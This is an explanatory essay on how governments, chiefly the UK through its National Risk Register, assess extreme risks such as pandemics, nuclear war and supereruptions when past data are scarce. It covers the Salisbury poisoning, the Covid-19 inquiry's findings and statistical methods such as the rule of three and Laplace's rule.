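# Assessing existential and extreme risks for policy when there is little historical data

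## What is an extreme risk, and why is past data not enough?

An extreme risk is a risk of very great harm from an event that is rare or has never happened. The usual examples are a pandemic worse than any on record, nuclear war, a volcanic supereruption, a large asteroid impact, severe climate change and loss of control of advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Governments must decide how much to spend on preventing and preparing for such events. Most tools officials use to judge ordinary risks need a record of past cases, but for extreme risks that record is short, very old or empty. Scientists and civil servants therefore combine evidence from geology, near misses, models of causes and expert judgement.

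### The Salisbury poisoning

A British case from 2018 shows the difficulty on a small scale. On 4 March, Sergei Skripal, a former Russian military intelligence officer who had come to Britain in a prisoner exchange, and his daughter Yulia collapsed in the centre of Salisbury. Attackers had put a Novichok, one of a family of nerve agents from a secret Soviet research programme, on his front door handle. Very small amounts of these agents can kill. Almost four months later Dawn Sturgess, who had no connection with the Skripals, collapsed in nearby Amesbury after her partner gave her what looked like a bottle of perfume. It held the same agent, and she died on 8 July. In the public inquiry's *Report into the death of Dawn Sturgess*, Hughes (2025) knew of no other Novichok poisoning in the United Kingdom before or since.

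One person died, so Salisbury was nowhere near a global catastrophe, but like the larger risks, it lacked a precedent. The nearest earlier cases, such as the polonium poisoning in London in 2006 and the sarin attacks in Tokyo in 1995, involved other substances. Defra, the environment department, led the clean-up. One of its officials later told a panel in Cambridge that the number of contaminated sites grew rapidly to 12 and that officials were dealing with a persistent, novel agent about which little was known (Parrish, 2019, *Extreme Risks*).

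The Government Office for Science and the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl) supplied much of the science. The Office brings scientific evidence and long-term thinking into policy, and it runs the Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE), which advises ministers in a crisis. Dstl, a Ministry of Defence agency, provides scientific expertise for defence and security, and its chemists identified the agent.

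The claim that "little was known" needs some qualification. By mid-April ministers were telling Parliament, in Hansard's *Written Statements* (2018), that they had a "clear scientific understanding of how the agent works and is spread". The gaps in knowledge were more practical. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to Defra comments about the ‘hotspots’ of nerve agent*, the toxicologist Chris Morris said that scientists did not know a great deal about how agents of this class break down in the environment. Chemistry World reported that Dstl's chemists found no suitable commercial cleaning product, so they developed their own formulations during the clean-up. CNN's *Salisbury declared Novichok-free nearly a year after nerve agent attack* (2019) reports that the work took about 190 military personnel and nearly a year. The final count of sites is also a little uncertain, as Dstl's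 *Salisbury nerve agent attack 2018* gives 14 and does not explain why this differs from other counts.

The hardest question was whether more Novichok was lying about somewhere. In mid-March a health official drafted a reasonable worst-case scenario, which British planners routinely use to describe the worst plausible version of a risk, excluding highly unlikely extremes. The draft listed three ways more Novichok might turn up: a second targeted attack, an animal disturbing it, or a person stumbling on some that had been discarded. It gave no likelihood for any of them. Officials considered telling the public not to pick up unfamiliar objects, but decided against it. According to notes of an interview with one official that June, they did not want to "stoke panic" over a hypothetical and had assumed that the assassin was acting "professionally".

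Hughes judged that decision reasonable given what was known at the time. Trained assassins seemed unlikely to abandon such a lethal substance where a passer-by could find it, and a warning would have had to cover Salisbury, the railway to London and much of London itself. But he faulted officials for not recording the decision. On the earlier question of how much danger Skripal had been in, he argued that people who think a risk is small should still write down why, because writing exposes the factors they have left out and lets others revisit the reasoning.

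The drafter took about a week to list the possibilities. Nobody had past cases to show how likely they were, so an assumption about how assassins behave took the place of that evidence.

### What counts as a catastrophe

Researchers have narrower terms for the largest harms. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), at the University of Cambridge, studies risks that could lead to human extinction or the collapse of civilisation, and ways to reduce them. In *Written evidence (RSK0063)*, submitted to a parliamentary committee, CSER's Avin, Sundaram and colleagues define global catastrophic risks as those that could cause significant loss of life or value across the globe. The literature offers two thresholds for such risks, the death of at least 10% of humanity or more than 10 million deaths. For existential risk, they use the philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition, which covers premature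 extinction and also the permanent and drastic destruction of humanity's potential. They reserve "extreme risk" for global catastrophic and existential risks together. Officials use the phrase more loosely, and the Cambridge panel that discussed Salisbury met under the title of "extreme risk".

The US Congress defined these terms differently in the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022, whose definitions are now in Title 6 (Domestic Security) of the U.S. Code. Under the Act, only the potential for an outcome that would result in human extinction counts as an existential risk. A global catastrophic risk is the risk of events "consequential enough to significantly harm or set back human civilization" at the global scale, with no numerical threshold. The Act defines "global catastrophic and existential threats" more broadly, including threats that may cause systemic failure or destruction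 of critical infrastructure.

These differences change which events an assessment counts. With a world population of about 8 billion, 10% is 800 million people, eighty times the lower threshold of 10 million. The influenza pandemic of 1918 killed well over 10 million people but only about 2.5% of humanity, so it is a global catastrophe by the lower threshold and falls far short of the higher one. Avin and colleagues write that nobody now living has experienced a disaster of this kind. That is true for the 10% threshold but not for the 10 million threshold, since the Second World War killed several times that many people. An analyst estimating how often global catastrophes happen will therefore find several in the twentieth century or none, depending on the threshold.

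A threshold based only on deaths also covers causes that nobody means to include. *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024), the assessment that the Act requires, written by researchers at the American policy institute RAND, points out that cancer kills about 10 million people a year and cardiovascular disease more than 20 million. The threshold only makes sense if it tacitly refers to a new and sudden event, but that would exclude slow harms, including much of the damage from climate change. Willis and colleagues kept slow harms in and added three kinds of consequence to mortality: damage to ecosystems, breakdown of economies and governments, and loss of human capabilities such as health and control over one's surroundings.

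What counts as an existential risk also varies by definition. Under Bostrom's, a world government that permanently oppressed humanity could be an existential catastrophe even if it killed no one. Under the American definition it would not be one, though it might well count as a global catastrophe. The meaning of "extinction" varies too, because some researchers apply the word once fewer than 5,000 people remain.

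The wording has had the most political weight in discussions of climate change. Pielke (2024), in *Global Existential Risks*, read the American assessment as showing that climate change is not an existential risk, which is fair under the Act's definition. He also quotes its discussion of a threshold for a global health catastrophe, the death of 25% of the population, or 2 billion people. The assessment calls this a very high bar and finds no published study that suggests a single event of that size. A threshold of 10 million deaths over a century would be far easier to reach. Analysts who agree on the facts about the climate can therefore disagree about whether climate change is an extreme risk because they use different thresholds.

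### Likelihood, consequence and the missing evidence

Risk combines the likelihood of an event with its consequence, and analysts often multiply the two. Willis and colleagues estimate that an asteroid about 3 kilometres across hits Earth roughly once every 10 million years. Suppose, for illustration, that such an impact would kill a billion people. The expected loss is then a billion divided by 10 million, or 100 deaths a year, far fewer than die on British roads.

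Expected deaths per year, calculated by multiplying an event's annual probability by its death toll, is useful for comparing risks, but it doesn't distinguish a hundred deaths every year from a billion deaths at once every 10 million years. Only the second could bring down a civilisation. The figure is also no more reliable than the less certain of its two inputs. If the billion-death event happened every 1 million years instead, the expected loss would be 1,000 deaths a year rather than 100. This uncertainty is tolerable for asteroids, because astronomers and geologists have good grounds for their estimates of the rate. But published estimates of the chance of a nuclear war this century run from negligible to more than 80%, so the expected loss could be anywhere from almost nothing to more than 80% of the war's death toll.

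For ordinary risks, officials have three main ways to estimate these numbers. They can count past events, as a flood planner does with decades of river levels and an insurer does with millions of motor claims. They can run a trial, giving a vaccine to one group and a placebo to another. Or they can evaluate a policy by comparing places that adopted it with similar places that did not.

These methods work poorly for extreme risks. There is no series of nuclear wars from which to estimate a frequency, and a global arms treaty can't be tested in a randomized trial. It is also hard to tell whether prevention works. If a government spends heavily on preventing an unprecedented pandemic and no such pandemic comes, that outcome gives almost no information about whether the spending helped. Evaluators can still check intermediate steps, such as whether a laboratory detects a new pathogen quickly.

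Reviews after the event help, though a single event provides little data. Hughes records that in late June 2018 an official at the Government Office for Science began a review of the Salisbury response to draw out its lessons. The interview notes about the "professional" assassin come from that review. Sturgess collapsed on 30 June, before the review was finished.

Even this kind of learning is impossible with existential catastrophes. Avin and colleagues note that such events allow no meaningful recovery, so they are unprecedented by definition and any response has to come before they happen.

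### Chance, ignorance and deep uncertainty

Risk analysts distinguish two kinds of uncertainty. Aleatory uncertainty is chance variation, such as the roll of a fair die, which stays unpredictable however well one knows the die. Epistemic uncertainty is lack of knowledge, such as not knowing whether the die is loaded, and more evidence can reduce it. In the American assessment, Willis and colleagues use the terms in nearly the opposite way. They call uncertainty aleatory when people could in principle resolve it with evidence, and epistemic when the answer is unknowable.

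The uncertainty about contamination in Salisbury was epistemic, because the agent either was or was not on a given doorknob and a swab could help to show which. Cox's *Salisbury poisonings and decontamination* describes how two Dstl statisticians planned the sampling. They placed samples along the routes in witness statements and on objects that people often touch, then added random locations to catch what the witnesses had missed. To keep the plans simple, they treated each result as either clear or in need of decontamination, and teams repeated the testing and cleaning until a site passed. Removing this kind of uncertainty takes a lot of work (Dstl analysed more than 7,000 environmental and medical samples), but the method is well understood.

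The risk from discarded Novichok was harder to estimate. In July 2018, after police had shared what they knew of the attackers' movements, experts at a SAGE meeting concluded that any remaining agent might be "somewhere within a large area or indeed nowhere in the UK". No sampling plan can cover that. John Aston, then chief scientific adviser at the Home Office, told the inquiry that scientists could not say how likely it was that material had been discarded. This comes close to deep uncertainty, where experts cannot agree on the probabilities, the model that should produce them, or even the possible outcomes.

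Most extreme risks mix all three. One example is a supereruption, which throws out at least 1,000 cubic kilometres of volcanic deposits. The date of the next one is effectively a matter of chance. The long-run rate is uncertain because our knowledge is limited, and geologists can improve the estimate by finding more old eruptions. Whether modern food supplies and governments would survive several years of volcanic cooling is much closer to deep uncertainty, since no industrial society has been through it.

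### Three groups of risks

Willis and colleagues group their six hazards by the type of process that causes them, and this grouping is also a fair guide to how useful past data is for assessing each hazard.

Asteroid impacts and supereruptions are natural processes with a long physical record. Asteroids about 30 metres across, large enough to devastate a city, hit Earth roughly once a century, and those 300 metres across roughly once in 100,000 years. Geologists have identified 47 supereruptions, the latest at Taupō in New Zealand about 26,000 years ago, and erosion and burial have certainly hidden others. The American assessment puts the annual probability of a supereruption at 6.7 in 100,000, or about one in 15,000 years. The probability over the 30 years specified in the Act is 0.2%. Human activity hardly affects the rates of impacts and eruptions, so old data remain valid. But the data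 are much better evidence of how often these events happen than of how one would affect a world of 8 billion people.

Human activity causes or strongly influences pandemics, nuclear war and climate change, and the nature of these risks is changing, so past records describe conditions that no longer exist. Faster travel, closer contact with animals and advances in biotechnology raise the danger of a pandemic, while better medicine lowers it, so the frequency of past outbreaks is a poor guide to the next century. The strength of the evidence also varies within a single hazard. Willis and colleagues found strong evidence that natural pandemics will become more common, but little evidence for judging the risk of a laboratory accident or a deliberately engineered pathogen. Physicists understand the direct effects of nuclear weapons well, but the likelihood of nuclear war depends on the decisions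 of a few leaders and can change within days.

AI is the only novel process on the list. It has caused no catastrophe, so we cannot estimate a rate from past events, and the likelihood of one depends on choices about safety and use that developers and governments are still making. In 2024 Willis and colleagues found little empirical evidence and little rigorous modelling of the risk. Researchers have since learned much more about how AI systems behave, but this is evidence about possible causes, which assessors still have to use in place of a record of outcomes.

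In Britain, such different risks are compared by the Cabinet Office, the central government department that coordinates national risk assessment. Its *National Risk Register* is the public version of the classified National Security Risk Assessment. The current edition, *National Risk Register 2026* (2026), came out on 14 July.

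## How does a national risk register rate a catastrophe?

The 2026 edition covers 95 risks, including floods, terrorist attacks, a nationwide power cut and a pandemic. Officials score them all on the same two scales, likelihood and impact, so that planners can compare a flood with a cyber attack. The pandemic entry is the most useful example because a pandemic is one of the few extreme risks that officials score in public, and because Covid-19 tested an earlier version of the entry.

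### How a pandemic gets its score

Each risk is assigned to a "lead government department", the one that deals with the subject day to day. For pandemics this is the Department of Health and Social Care. The department first writes a reasonable worst-case scenario. In *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026), the UK Government describes a pandemic of "disease X", the World Health Organization's term for an illness that an as yet unknown pathogen might cause, in which up to half the population develops symptoms.

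The UK Health Security Agency (UKHSA), the public health body for infectious disease and other health emergencies, has published a more detailed influenza scenario in its *Health Security Risk Assessment (HSRA)* (2026), adapted from the previous edition of the register. The scenario has several waves over two years, and 33.5 million people develop symptoms. Of these, 4% need hospital care, and a quarter of the hospital patients (about 335,000 people) need the highest level of critical care. The economic cost is £1.9 trillion. An earlier edition of the register, on a Cabinet Office website, gave a figure of up to 840,000 deaths, which is about 2.5% of 33.5 million. That edition assumed that neither government measures nor changes in people's behaviour would slow the virus.

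The register next rates likelihood, which the Cabinet Office's *Risk assessments* defines as the chance that the worst-case scenario will happen at least once in a set period. The period is five years for accidents and natural hazards, and two years for malicious risks, such as terrorism and cyber attacks, because those threats change faster. Both likelihood and impact have five grades.

| Score | Likelihood | Impact |
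|---|---|---|
| 5 | over 25% | catastrophic |
| 4 | 5–25% | significant |
| 3 | 1–5% | moderate |
| 2 | 0.2–1% | limited |
| 1 | under 0.2% | minor |

Officials grade the impact by considering seven kinds of harm: to human welfare, essential services, the economy, public behaviour, security, the international order and the environment. The most severe consequences drive the overall score.

Panels of experts from industry, local bodies, charities and universities then challenge the department's work, partly to guard against groupthink. The Cabinet Office reports in *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (2026) that each panel has an independent chair. Finally, the risk goes onto a five-by-five matrix of likelihood and impact. A novel pandemic is rated 5–25% for likelihood and catastrophic for impact, the same as in 2023, according to The National's *New government register lists most serious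 threats posed to the UK* (2023). A failure of the water supply is in the same cell, after officials raised its impact to catastrophic in 2026 following further analysis of the effects on essential services.

The matrix includes only acute risks, which are events with a beginning and an end that call for an emergency response. Climate change, antimicrobial resistance and the effects of AI cause damage over years, and the government assesses such "chronic risks" by a separate method. It published its first analysis of them in July 2025. In a progress report that month, the UK Government (2025) counted 26 chronic risks under seven themes. Departments must also show how chronic risks affect the acute risks they are responsible for, such as how a warmer climate changes the danger of a heatwave. The split makes sense for emergency planners, who can do little with a plan for a slow decline. But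 the matrix can't be used to judge whether climate change is a greater danger than a pandemic. In its assessment for the US Congress, by contrast, RAND covered slow and sudden harms in the same analysis.

### What Covid-19 exposed

From 2005 until the eve of Covid-19, British officials ranked pandemic influenza as the most serious civil emergency the country could face. Heather Hallett, the retired judge who chairs the public inquiry into Covid-19, concluded that Britain was ill prepared for the pandemic, although in 2019 many people there and abroad had believed it was among the best prepared countries in the world. Hallett (2024), in *Module 1 report*, attributed much of this lack of preparation to the risk assessment itself.

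The United Kingdom's 2019 National Security Risk Assessment had two scenarios for infectious disease in humans: an influenza pandemic that killed 820,000 people, and a new disease other than influenza that caused 2,000 casualties and 200 deaths. By June 2023, the country's official count of deaths involving Covid-19 was above 225,000, more than a thousand times the toll in the scenario for a new disease.

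The figure of 200 came from the SARS outbreak of 2002–03 and was less certain than it looked. The government's Advisory Committee on Dangerous Pathogens had called an event on that scale likely, but warned that it could not estimate the likelihood or impact of anything larger. The health department nevertheless based the scenario on SARS alone. Planners across the country could reasonably conclude from it that a disease other than influenza would never become a pandemic.

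Officials also made opposite assumptions about the response in the two scenarios. For influenza, they assumed no countermeasures, reasoning that the effect would depend on the virus. For a new disease, they assumed that basic contact tracing would bring the outbreak under control. The estimates of 820,000 deaths from influenza and 200 from a new disease are therefore not directly comparable.

Planning was strongly shaped by the assumption that influenza would make half the population ill whatever anyone did. This justified preparing hospital beds, antiviral drugs and mortuaries, but gave little reason to prepare for testing, tracing and quarantine. Matt Hancock, the health secretary when Covid-19 arrived, called this a failure of "doctrine". Chris Whitty, England's chief medical officer, "half" agreed. He thought officials had given too little thought to stopping a pandemic, but also needed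 a practical plan for when everything else had failed. In 2013 Mark Walport, then the government's chief scientific adviser, had already written to the prime minister that officials used the assessment fairly well for handling emergencies but only variably for preventing them. He repeated the point to officials twice in 2014.

Officials also assessed each emergency largely on its own. In July 2019 Walport's successor, Patrick Vallance, wrote to the Cabinet Office that the method did not capture how one risk can set off or amplify another. The official in charge agreed that this was worth exploring. The country went into lockdown less than a year later, and the economy shrank by 25% between February and April 2020. A government board later noted that the lockdown caused part of this fall, and that the risk assessment had never covered the effects of such measures.

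Hallett found two further flaws. Officials had defined vulnerability mainly by age and medical condition, so they missed people who were at risk because of poverty or poor housing. They had also failed to connect the assessment to the country's ability to respond. A country that can test and trace on a large scale faces a smaller risk from the same virus, but the method did not account for this.

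Katharine Hammond, who ran the Cabinet Office unit behind the assessments, defended the approach. She told the inquiry that nobody can plan for everything, so the system used a few scenarios to identify the capabilities the country needed and relied on adapting those capabilities quickly. Her unit did not have the staff to write many pandemic scenarios. Several departments went further and described Covid-19 as a "black swan", an event beyond reasonable foresight.

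Hallett rejected that description, and the evidence supports her. Two dangerous coronaviruses, SARS and MERS, had emerged in the previous two decades, and the epidemiologist Jimmy Whitworth told her that a coronavirus pandemic had been a "reasonable bet". Hammond's point about resources is a stronger argument against adding dozens of scenarios than against adding one. Hallett also accepted that nobody could expect a country to be fully prepared for an unknown disease on this scale. It is hard to know how much a better scenario would have helped. South Korea built up laboratory networks and isolation capacity after a MERS outbreak in 2015, and it detected and isolated Covid-19 cases quickly in January 2020. But it had learned from a real outbreak, and an entry in a risk assessment might not have prompted ministers to act in the same way.

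### Alice and Cygnus

A country that has been lucky enough to avoid a kind of disaster can gain some experience of it through exercises. British officials ran several, and two in 2016 raised problems much like those the country faced in 2020.

In February, Exercise Alice simulated an outbreak of MERS in England that began with three patients and grew to 50 confirmed cases with 650 possible contacts. The participants asked about South Korea, which had quarantined about 17,000 people, and discussed restricting movement and using hotels for isolation. The exercise produced 12 actions, including a briefing paper on the Korean outbreak, a plan for scaling up tests and a comparison of the costs and benefits of quarantine and self-isolation. The health department did not assign these actions to anyone. Officials partly completed some of them, but never produced the Korean paper or the planning for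 quarantine.

Exercise Cygnus, in October, was far larger. More than 950 people took part over three days, in a simulated influenza pandemic that affected up to half the population and caused between 200,000 and 400,000 excess deaths. The participants concluded that the country's plans and capabilities were not sufficient for a severe pandemic. But the exercise opened in the seventh week of the outbreak, so nobody could practise stopping the virus at the start.

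Ministers discussed the results in February 2017 and asked for detailed scenarios of different kinds of pandemic and for work on "more radical measures" to control transmission. Officials set up a board to follow through, but its work plan left out both requests. The ministerial committee did not meet again, and the board did not meet between November 2018 and November 2019. Hancock told the inquiry that he had found the board's existence "reassuring".

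Secrecy made this worse. Only 8 of 42 local resilience forums, which bring together councils, emergency services and health bodies to plan for emergencies in their area, took part in Cygnus. The Local Government Association did not learn of Alice until the autumn of 2022. Its chief executive said that knowing about the discussion of quarantine would have changed local plans. Together, the two exercises had raised most of the questions that mattered in 2020, but Hallett found no sign that anyone in the health department or its public health agency had considered the results together and asked how to slow a new disease that spread like influenza.

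### What the government changed

Hallett recommended that the governments of the United Kingdom assess a range of scenarios for each risk instead of relying on single worst-case scenarios. She said they should also consider prevention, links between risks, the effects on vulnerable people and the country's capacity to respond. The Royal Academy of Engineering had given much the same advice in September 2021, when it completed the first external review of the National Security Risk Assessment.

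In its formal reply of January 2025, the UK Government (2025) agreed that planning should not rest on a single scenario, and pointed out that its guidance already required departments to write several. But it kept the reasonable worst case as the "appropriate benchmark" for building general emergency capabilities. It promised to state the assumptions behind each scenario more clearly and to give the variations more prominence.

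By July 2026 part of this was in place. Eight of the 95 risks in the new register are linked scenarios, and the panels of outside experts include one on vulnerable people. Pandemic planning now covers five routes of transmission (air, food and water, blood and sex, contact, and insects and ticks), whereas the old scenario assumed influenza. UKHSA has separate scenarios for influenza and coronavirus pandemics. The coronavirus scenario has 10 million confirmed infections and 100,000 deaths in the first year, which puts it in the gap that Hallett criticised.

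Officials held another exercise, Pegasus, in the autumn of 2025. The Cabinet Office calls it the largest national pandemic exercise the country has run. Hallett had asked for a public report within three months of any exercise, but the government said reports on its largest exercises could take up to 12 months.

The scoring method has hardly changed. Each risk still has one reasonable worst-case scenario and one place on the matrix. The main pandemic scenario is now "disease X", but it assumes that 50% of the population falls ill, the same share that officials assumed for influenza in 2014. UKHSA's analysts expected a disease X to resemble one of their existing scenarios, but they did not consider their method, which closely follows the register's, suitable for an "entirely hypothetical threat". Within five weeks, one part of government declined to score disease X and another gave it a likelihood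 of 5–25%. That range is defensible as the chance of some severe pandemic, for which there is a historical record, but it can't measure the danger from an unknown pathogen.

### What one cell can hide

The policy researcher Sam Hilton argued in evidence on the British system that its short time horizon, exclusion of extremes and single likelihood score all hide highly uncertain risks.

A risk's likelihood score depends on the period being assessed. A catastrophe with a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening in any year has a 0.5% chance of happening over five years, which gives it a likelihood score of 2, and a nearly 10% chance over a century. A minister can much more easily leave the matter to a successor when looking at the five-year figure. Before 2019 the government had a separate security assessment that covered the next 20 years. Officials then merged it with the five-year assessment of civil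 emergencies, and the merged version screened risks by their likelihood over one to two years.

Plotting likelihoods measured over two different periods on one axis also distorts comparisons. An accident with a 2% chance each year is measured over five years, which gives it a chance of almost 10% and a score of 4. A terrorist attack with the same annual chance scores 3, because its chance is only 4% over the two years used for attacks.

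The register excludes extreme risks at two levels. At the first, officials leave out risks they consider too unlikely to assess. In 2014 and 2016 they left out anything with less than a 1 in 20,000 chance of happening within five years. In 2019 the cut-off was 1 in 100,000 over one to two years. At the rate given in the RAND assessment, a supereruption somewhere in the world has a chance of about 1 in 3,000 over five years, so it would pass on likelihood alone. A 3-kilometre asteroid impact has a chance of about 1 in 2 million over the same period and would be excluded.

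Officials probably exclude more when they choose how severe a scenario to use for each included risk. The pandemic scenario with 840,000 deaths implies that about one sick person in 40 dies. Early in the SARS outbreak, about one in ten did. A virus as deadly as SARS that made as many people ill as the scenario assumes would kill more than 3 million people in Britain. The epidemiologist Mark Woolhouse told the inquiry that Covid-19 was possibly "quite far from the top" of the scale of potential pandemics. The deadlier version may be too unlikely to plan for, but readers can't tell from the matrix, because it shows a rating only for the milder one.

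In a risk register, the likelihood score and the impact score can refer to different events. A 2018 briefing for Hancock put the chance of an influenza pandemic at 3% a year, because there had been three in the twentieth century, and the worst-case toll at 750,000 deaths. The 3% was the chance of any influenza pandemic, not of one that severe. None of the three had killed as many as 250,000 people in Britain, and the 1957 pandemic killed about 5,000. Multiplying the two numbers would therefore overstate the expected deaths from influenza. The same assessment badly understated the danger from everything else.

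GB News' *Pandemic odds top 25% as UKHSA flags respiratory infections as biggest threat* reported that UKHSA put the chance of an influenza or coronavirus pandemic above 25% over five years, a higher band than the national register's. The choice of scenario may also explain this recent disagreement, because UKHSA's coronavirus scenario is much milder than the one with 840,000 deaths, and milder events are more likely.

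Very different disasters get the same score at the top of the impact scale. UKHSA's scale gives any event with more than 5,000 deaths the maximum fatality score of 5, so a pandemic that killed 100,000 people would get the same fatality score as one that killed everybody. The national matrix is similarly coarse, and puts a nuclear exchange that does not involve Britain or its allies in the same cell as major flooding.

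A risk matrix can also hide how uncertain a score is. A flood planner with decades of river levels and a panel guessing at an unprecedented attack may both arrive at 1–5%, and their risks will sit side by side on the matrix. UKHSA uses arrows to show its confidence in each score. A high-confidence score has no arrow, a moderate-confidence score has an arrow into the next grade, and a low-confidence score has an arrow across two grades. This is an easy improvement, but it would still understate the uncertainty about a risk for which serious estimates range from almost zero to 80%.

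A House of Lords committee examined the same system in *Preparing for Extreme Risks* (2021). It thought governments spent too much effort reacting to the latest crisis and too little on long-term resilience, and it proposed an Office for Preparedness and Resilience under a government chief risk officer. Such an office might give somebody a reason to care about the risks rated least likely, but it would not by itself make their scores more reliable.

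In Switzerland's 2020 national risk analysis, the Federal Office for Civil Protection described three versions of each hazard (significant, major and extreme) and used the major one to place the hazard on its chart. Planners can therefore read what the extreme version might involve, even though it has no score. This goes some way towards what Hallett wanted, but each hazard's position on the chart still depends on a single scenario. The office estimated how often natural disasters and accidents would happen, but for deliberate attacks it asked experts only how plausible they were, which avoided giving attacks a percentage that nobody can support.

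### The case for the matrix

Much of this criticism treats the matrix as a measurement of risk, but its defenders see it as a planning tool, and it works fairly well as one. A hospital manager preparing for staff absences needs to know roughly how many people might be ill and for how long. The plan would be much the same whether the chance of a pandemic was 8% or 20%. The scenario also gives England's 38 local resilience forums and the water and power companies the same emergency to prepare for. Many emergencies have similar consequences, so a plan for one can help with another that nobody foresaw.

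With common scales, each department must also put its claims in a form that others can challenge, and a minister can see at a glance that a pandemic and a failure of the water supply both deserve attention. Without them, the best-known risks or the most persuasive departments would probably get the money. Under this system, a pandemic stayed at the top of the list for about 15 years before Covid-19, although it was the wrong kind of pandemic and officials used the warning badly.

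The matrix is a much weaker guide to how much to spend on prevention, or which of two catastrophic risks is worse. The Royal Academy of Engineering concluded that likelihood should not be the main basis for setting priorities, because officials can't estimate it with confidence for every risk. It wanted decisions to depend on impact and how well prepared the country is. Hallett agreed. So did Oliver Letwin, a former minister for resilience, who thought it was a mistake to focus on likelihood when a very unlikely event could have huge effects.

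The government promised to pilot this approach by 2026. Work with the Academy had begun by the middle of 2025, but the 2026 guide still plots impact against likelihood. Preparedness is easier to check than the probability of an unprecedented event, since an inspector can count laboratories and test a plan. But a country is unprepared for countless disasters, and Hammond's objection about resources applies fully here. Officials who rank risks by impact and preparedness also still have to judge likelihood when they decide which scenarios are plausible enough to list.

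## What can a short or empty record tell us?

The 3% annual chance of an influenza pandemic in Hancock's 2018 briefing is a base rate. A base rate is the number of times an event has happened divided by the number of years or cases in which it could have happened. Here, that is three pandemics in the 100 years of the twentieth century. Base rates are the usual starting point for judging likelihood and are easy to calculate, but it is less clear how far to trust one based on three events or none.

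### Three pandemics in a century

At 3% a year, the chance of at least one pandemic in five years is 1 − 0.97^5, or about 14%. On the register's scale, this looks like a fairly secure score of 4.

But a century with three pandemics is compatible with a wide range of underlying rates. For rare events that happen independently of each other, statisticians use the Poisson distribution, which gives the probability of each possible count at a given average rate. They can also use it to infer a range of rates from an observed count. If pandemics came at an average of 0.6 a century, the probability of three or more in a century would be 2.5%, and at 8.8 a century, the probability of three or fewer would also be 2.5%. The rates in between form the 95% confidence interval. They imply anything from a 3% to a 35% chance of a pandemic over five years, so an official with only this count to go on could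 have defended a score of 3, 4 or 5.

Even the count of past pandemics depends on the definition used. The table of past outbreaks in Hallett's report has four influenza pandemics in the twentieth century. The extra one, in 1977, killed about 700,000 people worldwide and does not seem to have come from an animal. The table also has three pandemics of any kind since 1889 that killed more than 100,000 people in Britain, which gives a rate of about 2.2% a year. But starting the period at an event biases the rate upwards. Starting in 1895, after the first of those three pandemics had ended, leaves two in 132 years, or 1.5% a year.

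The twentieth century had no pandemic as severe as the briefing's worst case, in which 750,000 British people die. Dividing zero pandemics by 100 years gives an annual chance of zero, which is plainly wrong.

### When nothing has happened

No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945. If the chance of this happening is the same every year, p, then the chance of n years without it is (1 − p)^n, which for small p is very close to e^(−pn). To find the largest p that still fits the record reasonably well, we can set this equal to 5%. Since e^(−3) is almost exactly 5%, pn is about 3, and p is about 3/n.

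By the rule of three, after n years without an event, the upper 95% limit on its annual chance is about 3 divided by n. Doctors use the rule for side effects that have not appeared in a trial. If none of 300 patients has a stroke, the true risk could still be as high as 1%. For nuclear weapons, 81 years without an event gives an upper limit of about 3.7% a year.

A hundred years without a pandemic that causes 750,000 deaths also gives an upper limit of 3% a year for such a pandemic. If the briefing's figure is read as the rate for this worst case, it was about the highest rate consistent with the century's record.

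The rule of three gives an upper bound on p. For a single best estimate, analysts often use a rule that the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out in the eighteenth century. They first assume that every value of p between 0 and 1 is equally likely. They then weight each value by (1 − p)^n, the chance of n quiet years at that value, and take the weighted average. The integral of p(1 − p)^n from 0 to 1 is 1/((n + 1)(n + 2)), and the integral of the weights alone is 1/(n + 1). Dividing the first by the second gives 1/(n + 2). More generally, after s events in n years the estimate is (s + 1)/(n + 2). For nuclear weapons it is 1/83, or about 1.2% a year.

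The weak point of Laplace's rule is its starting assumption. With no data, the rule gives a 50% chance of nuclear use in the first year, which few people would choose as a starting point. Another common starting assumption, named after the statistician Harold Jeffreys, puts more weight on annual probabilities near 0 and 1. With the same 81 years of data, it gives 0.6% a year, half the figure from Laplace's rule.

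The quiet record rules out surprisingly little.

| Annual chance of nuclear use | Chance of 81 quiet years |
|---|---|
| 0.01% | 99% |
| 0.1% | 92% |
| 1% | 44% |
| 1.6% | 27% |
| 3.7% | 5% |
| 10% | 0.02% |

The record rules out a 10% annual chance of nuclear war, at least as a long-run average. But at 1.6% a year, which amounts to an 80% chance over a century and is close to the top of the published estimates, the world would still have had a better than one in four chance of avoiding nuclear war so far. The record helps even less in distinguishing between low probabilities. Someone who initially thought annual chances of 1% and 0.01% were equally likely should now favour the lower figure by only about two to one, even though the two differ by a factor of 100.

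Both rules also assume that the chance has been constant since 1945, which is hard to believe. *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) shows that when a rate varies, this kind of calculation limits only its average over the period. For example, the annual chance of nuclear use might have been 10% in ten past years of crisis and 0.1% in the other 71, or it might have been negligible until 2021 and 20% since. Each history would have had about a one in three chance of producing 81 years without nuclear use, but today's risk would be 200 times higher in the second.

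An analyst can respond by counting only the years that resemble the present, but that discards most of the evidence. With five comparable years, the upper limit rises to 45% a year, and Laplace's rule gives 14%. Anyone assessing a five-year-old technology is in the same position.

### Learning about large events from small ones

A record with no catastrophes may still contain hundreds of smaller events of the same kind. If their sizes follow a regular pattern, an analyst can extend the pattern to sizes nobody has seen. The result depends heavily on which pattern the analyst chooses.

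Suppose events of size 200 are a tenth as common as events of size 100. Under a power law, each doubling in size cuts the frequency by the same factor, so events of size 400 are a hundredth as common as events of size 100, and events of size 800 are a thousandth as common. Under an exponential distribution, each extra 100 units cuts the frequency by the same factor, so events of size 800 are only a ten-millionth as common. The two curves agree at 100 and 200, where the data are, but differ by a factor of 10,000 at 800. The power law has a fat tail, meaning that very large events are much more likely than a bell curve would imply.

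In 2013 Aaron Clauset and Ryan Woodard used this kind of extrapolation to estimate how likely an attack as large as those of 11 September 2001 had been. The 9/11 attacks killed nearly 3,000 people, almost six times as many as the next largest event in a worldwide database of terrorism going back to 1968. Clauset and Woodard fitted several curves to the upper tail of the data, and repeated the work on many random resamplings to see how much the estimate varied. They put the chance of at least one attack that large over the period at 11–35%, which makes 9/11 unlikely but not extraordinarily so. They got a similar result using only data up to 1998, so it did not depend on including the attacks themselves, and an analyst could have reached it that year. But even with thousands of attacks to learn from and a target size that had actually occurred, the top of the range is about three times the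 bottom.

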